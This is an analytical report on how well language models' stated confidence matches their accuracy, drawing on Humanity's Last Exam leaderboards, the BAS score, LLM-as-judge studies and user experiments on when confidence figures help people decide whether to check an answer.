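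Scale's leaderboard shows each model's accuracy and RMS calibration error but not its mean confidence. The two published figures do limit what the mean confidence can have been, because the average of several squared gaps is never smaller than the square of their average:

$$\text{RMS}^2 = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2 \;\ge\; \Bigl[\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)\Bigr]^2 = \bigl(\overline{\text{conf}}-\overline{\text{acc}}\bigr)^2$$

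As long as the groups include every answer, it follows that

$$\overline{\text{conf}} \le \overline{\text{acc}} + \text{RMS}.$$

GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89, so its mean confidence was at most about 92%. It would have reached that limit if the gap between confidence and accuracy had been the same in every group.

The table applies this limit to models from three companies. The figures up to GPT-5 come from the exam's creators. The later ones are Scale's, as reported in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* in February 2026 and in the article itself in May.

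| Company | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| OpenAI | o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
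| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |

### How much of the fall comes from accuracy

A model that stated 92% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 89 points at GPT-4o's accuracy and 46 points at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. Its error would almost halve even though its stated confidence never changed.

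Google's models come very close to this. If all three had stated 93% every time, their errors would have been 88, 71 and 47. Their actual errors were 88, 72 and 50. Their mean confidence may have changed somewhat, because the limit allows lower values, but greater accuracy is enough to explain the whole improvement.

OpenAI's GPT-5, by contrast, stated lower confidence than GPT-4o on the same questions, and calibration error fell by more than accuracy rose between the two models. GPT-5's mean confidence was at most 75%, while GPT-4o's was probably at least 82%. The GPT-4o figure assumes that the model was overconfident in every group, which is a safe guess because it got 97% of the questions wrong. Each gap between confidence and accuracy is then a fraction between 0 and 1. Squaring such a fraction can't make it larger, so the average gap is at least as large as the average squared gap, which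 is $0.89^2$, or 0.79. Adding the model's 3% accuracy gives 82%.

That change doesn't seem to have continued. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 19 points and the error fell by only 12 points. The Claude figures fit either explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean confidence could have been as low as 75% and Claude Opus 4.6's as high as 80%.

Some of the best-calibrated models come from earlier generations. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, as updated in August 2025, included two models with calibration errors of only 34 and 39. They answered 20.3% and 19.2% of the questions correctly, so their mean confidence was at most 54% and 58%. In autumn 2026, the model with an error of 34 still had the second-lowest error of the 53 models with a published figure on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the same benchmark. The most accurate model on that leaderboard answered 54.8% of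 the questions correctly and had an error of 39, the same as the model that had answered 19.2% correctly a year earlier.

The lowest error on the later leaderboard was 20, for a model with 46.5% accuracy. If that model had always stated 92% confidence, its error would have been about 46, so its stated confidence must have been much lower, averaging at most 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy but an error of 51. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in the confidence they state, and a company can reduce calibration error without waiting for greater accuracy.

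### Why the error can't show better separation

GPT-5's figures are consistent with percentages that are useless for telling its answers apart. If it had stated 75% every time and been right 25% of the time, its error would have been 50 and its AUROC 0.5. They are also consistent with perfect separation. If it had stated 100% for every right answer and 58% for every wrong one, the gaps would have been 0 points for a quarter of the answers and 58 for the rest. Then

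$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0^2 + 0.75 \times 0.58^2} \approx 0.50,$$

which is the same calibration error with an AUROC of 1. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but accuracy and calibration error can't locate it.

A low calibration error doesn't mean a model avoids wrong answers either. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the exam's main score gives no credit for "I don't know", and that its calibration error measures only how well a model estimates its accuracy after answering. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. Users would know to ignore its answers only if they asked for its confidence.

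### Questions chosen because older models failed them

The exam also makes older models look more overconfident than they were in ordinary use. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models of the time before submitting it. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts reached human reviewers.

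Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. If an exam includes only the 20 questions it got wrong, the model will probably state 80% confidence again but get almost none right. Its calibration error on the exam will then be close to 80 percentage points, even though its confidence matched its accuracy on all 100 questions.

The creators didn't use later models to select the questions, so the selection didn't remove those models' confident right answers in the same way. Part of the fall from 89 to about 50 may therefore reflect how the questions were chosen rather than better calibration. But the selection depended on whether answers were wrong, not on how much confidence the models stated, so it can't easily explain why GPT-5 stated lower confidence than GPT-4o on the same questions.

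It is fairer to compare models that all came out after the exam. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, accuracy rose by 24 points and calibration error fell by 22. Between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose and calibration error fell by 28 points each. The later OpenAI models also gained more in accuracy than they lost in error. Greater accuracy could therefore account for the whole improvement in all three families since mid-2025. However, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI list the later models separately because their developers had access to the questions, and a model that has seen some of the answers will be more accurate and better justified in its confidence than on new questions.

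Mistakes in the exam's answer key can make newer models look more overconfident than they are. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer with 100% confidence counts as badly overconfident. According to Wikipedia, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's creators partly confirmed this. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam, so if the problem were confined to those subjects, it would affect about 5% of the questions. That is too few to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50 points, but it will matter more as models approach full marks.

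### Reasoning models and chat models

Many of the newer models on the exam reason at length before they answer, which may have changed their confidence as well as their accuracy. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied how stated confidence changes as developers turn a chat model into a reasoning model. Developers can do this through distillation, in which the model learns from examples of another model's reasoning, and through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its attempts succeed. On tasks that depend heavily on reasoning, both methods could improve the calibration of stated percentages in successive steps.

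This agrees with Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, where reasoning models' percentages followed the true probabilities much more closely than other models' did. Whether reasoning improves separation is less clear. When Tao and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3 32B, ECE fell by more than half, but mostly because accuracy rose. AUROC improved only slightly. This comparison is cleaner than one between models from different years because the model was otherwise the same.

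Reasoning models didn't always state modest confidence on Humanity's Last Exam either. The reasoning model o1 was 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o, and its calibration error was 6 points lower, which is about what greater accuracy alone would produce. DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 8.5% and an error of 73 on the questions without images. A later version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was more accurate, at 14.0%, but its error rose to 78. Greater accuracy should have lowered the error, so the later version probably stated higher confidence.

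Zeng and colleagues also found that models tended to be more confident when their reasoning was shorter or less elaborate. This can be reasonable, because questions that take little working out are often easy. But short reasoning would be a misleading basis for confidence on questions where the model settles quickly on a tempting wrong answer.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

The same study found a drawback on factual questions, where reasoning models answered "I don't know" significantly less often. Zeng and colleagues call this a "reasoning tax" and attribute it to the models being less able to recognize what they know, though they limit the claim to small models. Another explanation is that right-or-wrong grading trained the models to guess even when they could tell they probably didn't know the answer. The explanations call for different remedies, because changing the reward would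 help a model that detects its uncertainty but doesn't express it, and wouldn't help a model that fails to detect it.

Declining to answer is the plainest way a model can express doubt, and users don't have to ask for a percentage to see it. A more accurate model may still decline less often. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test of factual recall, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate.

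The article defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, but that can't be right, because 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate would add up to more than 100%. The figures make sense if the rate is wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and questions the model declined to answer. This definition also reproduces the models' overall scores of 13 and 10, if a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one.

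| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54 | 40 | 6 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 33 | 24 | 57% |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than Claude but almost never declined one. Claude declined about a quarter of the questions, so when the models did answer, they were equally likely to be right. Judging them by overall accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Gemini's answers on this test were more trustworthy than Claude's.

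### Newer models as judges of text

Few studies have given older and newer models the same task and measured whether their confidence became more informative. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) comes closest, although its models judged texts instead of answering questions. Developers often use one language model to grade another's writing because human graders are slow and expensive. In Hsiao's tests, the model decided whether a text met a criterion, such as being faithful to its source, and gave its confidence from 0 to 100.

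The usual advice had been to rely on token probabilities rather than models' stated scores, because stated scores cluster on a few round numbers. A method called G-Eval prompts the judge model for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Hsiao compared it with stated confidence in four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). The models judged 1,700 machine-written summaries that experts had already rated, 17 for each of 100 documents.

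Kendall's tau measured agreement with the experts by comparing rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Agreement improved steadily from the older models to the newer ones for stated confidence, but went up and down for G-Eval. In the GPT-5 models, stated confidence was also less affected by how subjective the criterion was. This matters because the experts agreed well about whether a summary was consistent with its source but much less about whether it was relevant.

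Because Kendall's tau depends only on order, a model couldn't have improved it by lowering all its percentages. The improvement is therefore better evidence than a fall in calibration error would be that confidence has become more informative. But the score Hsiao ranked reflects both the judge's verdict and its confidence in that verdict, so tau would also improve if newer models gave better verdicts. The comparison also covers only one company's models. Anthropic has never made token probabilities available for Claude, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

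Hsiao also found that the generations respond differently to instructions. In one prompt, Hsiao told the judge that it had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and had it argue for both verdicts before choosing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this prompt and a simpler version of it reduced calibration error substantially, in the best case from 8.9% to 3.8% on 2,700 factual judgments. With the full prompt, newer models kept nearly all their accuracy, while older ones gave significantly worse verdicts.

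A calibration table would miss this change, which is useful because it lets users get more cautious percentages from a newer model just by asking. It also complicates comparisons between generations. If one prompt can more than halve a model's calibration error, two models with errors of 9% and 4% may differ only because researchers prompted them differently. A warning about past overconfidence would also lower the percentages of a perfectly calibrated model, making its calibration worse.

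### Two tests where confidence didn't become more informative

*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that newer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini were more accurate on questions like those in American neurology board exams, but their reported confidence tracked correctness less well. From ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT-5, accuracy after a correction for guessing rose from 57.6% to 78.8%, while the correlation between reported confidence and correctness fell from 0.18 to −0.09. From the first Gemini to Gemini 2.5, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 70.1%, and the correlation fell from 0.18 to −0.07.

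None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. The reported significance levels imply roughly 100 questions, few enough that chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. The results don't show that confidence became less informative, but they give no sign that it became more informative while accuracy rose by 21 and 51 points.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models on a very different task. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" on a biology exam. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and sex, and state their confidence in each match. Random matching would be right a third of the time. These are the results when the models saw the answers with no information about where they came from:

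| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +38 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | +60 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +65 |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 60 points for GPT-4o to 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose by 38 points and stated confidence fell by 22. But DeepSeek V4, which came out two years after GPT-4o, was about as inaccurate and stated slightly higher confidence.

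Lee also found that, for five of the six models, stated confidence had either no correlation with correctness or a negative one. Knowing which model had answered was a better guide to whether the answer was right than the confidence it stated. DeepSeek V4 stated 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 67% and was right 94% of the time.

Lee collected 3,225 usable responses, but they are repeated judgments of only three texts, and more repetitions can't show how the models would do with a fourth. The texts were also deliberately unusual. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal and hesitant answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. If formal writing usually comes from older people, a model that has learned this will be most confident about the most formal texts, and it will be wrong about those chosen to contradict the pattern. We should then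 expect a negative correlation between confidence and accuracy on these texts, even from a model whose confidence is informative about most writing.

Lee describes the work as a case study of how such errors happen and doesn't claim to estimate how common they are, so it is weak evidence about whether current models' confidence is generally informative. Meyer and colleagues' trivia results for two recent models suggest that it is, but they are based on very few mistakes by the models and include no older model for comparison.

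### Results for the newest models

Developers seem to have published little that would settle the question, judging by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review of their public reports.

Independent leaderboards only partly fill the gap. In autumn 2026, Scale Labs listed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.1% on Humanity's Last Exam but no calibration error. Its *Leaderboards* overview also gives no calibration error for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53.2% on Diamond, a newer version of the exam. The *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scores models by accuracy alone. It put Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on the exam's 2,158 questions without images.

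Changes to the question set also make the series harder to continue. Diamond has 1,000 questions selected from the original 2,500. Another version, HLE-Rolling, corrects mistakes and replaces some of the easier questions with harder ones. Both changes could affect calibration error even if a model's stated confidence stayed the same. Harder questions lower accuracy, which raises the error of a model that always states a high percentage. A corrected answer key gives models credit for high-confidence answers that were right but had been marked wrong.

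Scale could show whether separation is improving without running new tests, at least for the models whose calibration error it already reports. Calculating that error requires a stated percentage for each answer and a mark of right or wrong, and the same data are enough to calculate mean confidence and AUROC. Publishing those two measures next to accuracy would show whether a new model is right more often, states lower confidence, or more reliably gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

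## When stated confidence is reliable enough to act on

When an assistant gives an answer with a percentage for its confidence, the user can act on the answer straight away or check it first. The better choice depends on how much effort a check takes, how much harm an error would do and how likely the answer is to be right. The stated percentage helps only if it is a good estimate of that likelihood.

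### Weighing a check against an error

Suppose a check costs $c$, acting on a wrong answer costs $L$, and acting on a right one costs nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting unchecked costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Suppose also that a check always finds the right answer, so that a user who checks pays $c$ and never makes the error. Acting unchecked is then cheaper when $(1-p)L < c$, or

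$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If checking an answer takes 5 minutes and fixing an error would take an hour, skipping the check saves time on average only when the answer is more than about 92% likely to be right.

The two-level assistant stated 90% for 80 answers, of which 68 were right, and 60% for 20 answers, of which 8 were right. With $c = 1$, its user would pay these totals for the 100 answers:

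| Cost of an error | Threshold | Check nothing | Check only the 60% answers | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 36 | 38 | 100 |
| 5 | 80% | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 192 | 116 | 100 |

When checking an answer costs 1 and an error costs 5, the 80 answers marked 90% are reliable enough to act on, because 85% of them are right and the threshold is 80%. Their 12 errors cost 60 and checking the other 20 answers costs 20, for a total of 80, compared with 100 for checking everything. When an error costs 8, the threshold rises to 87.5%, which is more than the 85% of these answers that are right. A user who takes the stated 90% literally would still act on them, at a total cost of 116, and would have done better to check everything.

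An overstatement of 5 points does harm only when the threshold for acting lies between the stated percentage and the true one. Because that threshold differs between uses, no single level of calibration error is good enough for every purpose.

The two-level assistant's confidence can save its user money only when an error costs between about 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as a check. Below that range, acting on every answer is cheapest, and above it, checking every answer is. The constant assistant states 76% every time, so its user can only treat all the answers alike. When an error costs 5, that costs at least 100. The two-level assistant saves the user 20 because it separates right answers from wrong ones better.

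### When a check can fail

Checks don't always find the right answer. If a check corrects a wrong answer only with probability $r$, it saves $r(1-p)L$ on average, and the threshold falls to $1 - c/(rL)$. With $c = 1$, $L = 5$ and a check that corrects half of wrong answers, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. The user should then check less often because checking achieves less, even though the answers are no more reliable. If the remaining risk is too high, it may be better not to act on the answer.

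Checking can also lead people to reject a right answer. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical study, people who saw no measure of uncertainty could search the web and open links. They rejected 48% of the wrong answers, but also 17% of the right ones. At those rates, they would make fewer errors by accepting every answer if the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. The questions were hard and not everybody checked, so a careful search on an easier question should do better.

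### Correcting the percentages from past answers

A user with a record of which past answers were right can replace each stated percentage with the share of answers at that percentage that were right. For example, the two-level assistant's 90% becomes 85%. When an error counts as a loss of 8, a user following the corrected figures would check every answer, which reduces the total loss from 116 to 100.

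Assistants state many different percentages, some of them rarely, so the share of correct answers recorded at each percentage varies partly by chance. Isotonic regression, a common correction method, finds the corrected values that best fit the record without ever giving a higher stated percentage a lower corrected value. Suppose past answers marked 80% were right 70% of the time, and an equal number marked 85% were right 66% of the time. The method corrects both groups to 68%.

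Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied this correction to five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. It reduced the models' expected calibration error (ECE) from between 61 and 89 percentage points to between 1.5 and 6. These results used records of 1,000 answers, but smaller records also worked well. For OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, ECE fell from 64 points to 6 with a record of 50 answers, to 9 with 100, and to 24 with only 10.

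Fifty answers are enough to reveal a 60-point error, but too few to settle a close decision. If an assistant's 90% answers are right 85% of the time, the share correct in a sample of 50 has a standard error of 5 points, so the user couldn't tell whether the true accuracy was above or below a threshold of 87.5%. The user would need about 800 answers at that confidence level for the 2.5-point difference to be twice the standard error.

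This kind of correction can't fix poor discrimination. The 68 right answers and 12 wrong ones that the two-level assistant marked 90% all get the same new number, so the user still can't tell which to check. If the assistant separated its right and wrong answers perfectly, the user would need to check only the 24 wrong ones, no matter how much harm an error would do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability metacognitive sensitivity and argues that people need it to decide case by case whether to accept or override an AI's advice.

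The correction can also fail when the questions get harder. Suppose the two-level assistant meets questions on which it is right only half the time, but still puts 90% on the same shares of its right answers (89.5%) and wrong ones (50%). Its answers marked 90% are now right

$$\frac{0.895}{0.895 + 0.5} \approx 64\%$$

of the time, although the old record says 85%. If an error costs 5, a user who trusts the record acts on these answers at an average cost of 1.8 each, when checking would cost 1. The assistant is as good as before at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the correction fails only because errors are more common.

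A new model can make the record obsolete in the same way. GPT-5 stated lower confidence than GPT-4o on the same very hard questions, so a correction based on GPT-4o's answers could lower GPT-5's percentages too far. Meyer and colleagues warn that companies' updates may change both a model's accuracy and its calibration. A company can relabel a few hundred answers whenever it changes models, but few individual users will do this.

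### Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

Wu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) to measure what a user would gain or lose by acting on a model's percentages, which ECE doesn't show. They imagine a user who acts on an answer when the stated confidence $s$ is at least some threshold $t$, and otherwise declines it. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points, and declining earns nothing. This is the checking rule with $c$ as the unit. Compared with checking, acting on a right answer saves $c$ and acting on a wrong one loses an extra $L - c$, which is $t/(1-t)$ times as much when $t = 1 - c/L$.

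BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each the same weight. The user acts only at thresholds up to $s$, so the score for one answer is

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \displaystyle -\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $s$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest when $s = p$. A model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, as with the Brier score, but BAS penalizes confident errors much more severely. A wrong answer scores −0.3 at 60% confidence, −1.4 at 90% and −3.6 at 99%.

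The two-level assistant has a BAS of 0.45, and the constant assistant has 0.42. If the two-level assistant had given the same answers but stated 99% instead of 90%, its score would have fallen to 0.25. A user who never acts on the model's answers gets a score of zero, so a negative score means that following the model's percentages is worse than ignoring the model.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models stated a confidence along with each answer. These are the results for six of them:

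| Model | Accuracy, SimpleQA | BAS | Accuracy, MedQA | BAS | Accuracy, AIME | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | −0.48 | 92% | 0.76 | 67% | 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12% | −0.66 | 91% | 0.74 | 75% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | −1.30 | 91% | 0.70 | 12% | −5.06 |
| Mistral Medium | 20% | −1.26 | 85% | 0.57 | 30% | −1.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | −2.97 | 84% | 0.57 | 8% | −3.81 |
| Phi-4 | 9% | −3.63 | 81% | 0.39 | 15% | −6.52 |

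All 12 models scored below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on MedQA. A user who relied on GPT-4o's stated percentages could have gained on the medical questions but lost heavily on mathematics. The good medical scores also depend heavily on accuracy. A model as accurate as GPT-4o would have matched its score of 0.70 by stating 91% confidence on every medical question.

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA, and were about equally good at ranking their answers. Llama's BAS was much lower because it gave close to 100% confidence for more of its wrong answers. ECE doesn't show this difference, which matters to someone who acts only on very confident answers.

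The score also depends on choices that not every user would make. The penalty for an error at exactly 100% confidence would be infinite, so Wu and colleagues capped confidence at 99.99%, which limits the penalty to 8.2. A cap of 99.9999% would have raised the limit to 12.8 and lowered the scores of models that often express certainty. The score also weights all thresholds equally, so half the weight falls on thresholds below 50%, where an error is treated as less than twice as bad as a check. With a weighting for safety-critical uses, which gives more weight to high thresholds, GPT-4o's medical score falls from 0.70 to 0.47 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.76 to 0.60.

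On SimpleQA, the correction that sharply cut ECE raised the five models' BAS only to between 0.00 and 0.03, roughly what each would have scored by stating its average accuracy for every question. The corrected percentages no longer misled users, but they were still almost no help in choosing which answers to act on.

### Whether showing confidence improves people's decisions

People may not follow the rule even when the percentage is reliable. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* by asking 72 people to predict from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a statistical model. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to use the model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct N times out of 10". Participants gained 5 cents for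 a right final prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

People who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Without seeing it, people relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. Those who saw the confidence therefore trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, as they should, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

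The researchers suggest this was because people and the model found the same cases hard. Poor calibration can't explain it, because they had checked that the model's probabilities matched its results. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. People mostly agreed with the model already when it was confident, and when it was unsure they had only their own judgment, which was less accurate. The checking rule depends on the user having something better to turn to when an answer is doubtful, and these participants didn't.

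Villavicencio and colleagues gave people links and a search engine to check the assistant's answers, but the uncertainty figures they showed came from ordinary methods and may have been poor guides. People were right on 65.7% of the questions with no uncertainty display and on 61.7% with one percentage for the whole reply, a difference that could easily be chance. With the percentage, people reported searching the web for 53% of the questions the assistant got wrong and 38% of those it got right, compared with 57% and 48% without it. If that pattern is real, the percentage saved some unnecessary searches but didn't improve people's decisions.

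People can make good use of informative confidence and a safe alternative when they have both, as players did in Zhou and colleagues' game. But no real assistant is as informative as the best one in that game, and the players also learned the right answer after every round.

Better-calibrated numbers may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain or loan repayment and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Recalibration reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.09 to 0.01 for rain and from 0.06 to 0.01 for loans, but did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. The original errors were small, though, so there was much less to correct than in most chatbots.

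Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the researchers' settings, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, so the adjusted system would display roughly 90% when the true chance was 79%. This could help someone who reacts to the number by feel, but it would mislead anyone who puts it into the checking rule. The researchers measured how closely decisions followed the forecasts, not how good the decisions were.

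Telling people how accurate an AI is overall doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right on only 49.8% of the questions, and explanations didn't help. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as before, they would have been right much more often by accepting every answer. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants.

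An AI's displays of certainty can have a small effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated that confidence on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.9 when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.6 when it did not, and explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, the largest recent experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) had 5,151 American adults each judge one example of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. They varied whether the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), sources or none of these. Showing confidence or sources slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. On medical questions, people were sceptical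 whatever they saw. The experiment measured impressions, not decisions, so it can't show whether the displays would have prevented errors.

The researchers' interviews with eight users suggest that percentages help so little partly because people interpret them differently. Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the assistant had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to, even though the number is meant to help users decide what to check.

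### What a person without a record can do

The simplest option is to ask the assistant for a percentage. How a user asks matters, as Wu and colleagues found when they compared four ways of doing so on SimpleQA. A model could state its confidence with its answer, rate the answer in a separate step, list its three most likely answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, or list three answers first and give their probabilities in a separate step. These are the BAS results:

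| Model | With the answer | Separately | Three candidates | Three candidates, rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 |

Asking for three candidate answers and their probabilities in one message worked best for every model. But the models' ability to rank their answers hardly changed, so the gain came mostly from lower percentages. Every score was still below zero, so acting on the percentages was worse than ignoring the answers. Sharing the probability among three candidates might also make a model's confidence too low on questions it usually gets right, which the comparison didn't include.

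Asking for confidence separately has had mixed results. It greatly reduced the damage from GPT-4o-mini's overconfidence but did nothing for Phi-4. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, it slightly improved Claude Sonnet 5's ranking of its answers (AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.96) and slightly worsened DeepSeek Flash's (from 0.96 to 0.92), but each model made fewer than ten errors, too few to establish these differences. Pasting the answer into a new message as someone else's work may remove some of the model's bias towards its own answers. It doesn't solve the problem Kim and Kang found, that models give a plausible wrong answer almost as high a percentage as the right one.

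A user can also ask the same question again. If the answer changes, at least one version is wrong, so it's worth checking. Agreement is less informative because a model can repeat a misconception. DeepSeek Flash gave the same wrong answer every time on four of the nine trivia questions it missed. Even if it had repeated all 90 of its right answers every time, 4 of 94 unanimous answers would have been wrong. Acting on them unchecked would then make sense only if an error were less than about 23 times as bad as the trouble of checking an answer. Averaging the agreement rate with the model's stated percentage wasn't reliably better than using the stated percentage alone.

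Of these options, only checking a source brings in evidence from outside the model. Americans who use AI seem to prefer it. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 of them and found that looking for information online and reviewing the assistant's sources were among the most common ways to verify an answer, while asking for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the least common.

Some evidence suggests that sources help. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources got better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

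The benefit depends on opening the source and reading the relevant passage. A list of links can make an answer look researched even if nobody follows them, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people often don't. Assistants can also misreport a real page or invent one, and one interviewee had followed links to websites that didn't exist. For something like a tax rate, it is safer to go straight to the government's page. Checking there takes a few minutes and comes close to meeting the rule's assumption that a check finds the right answer.
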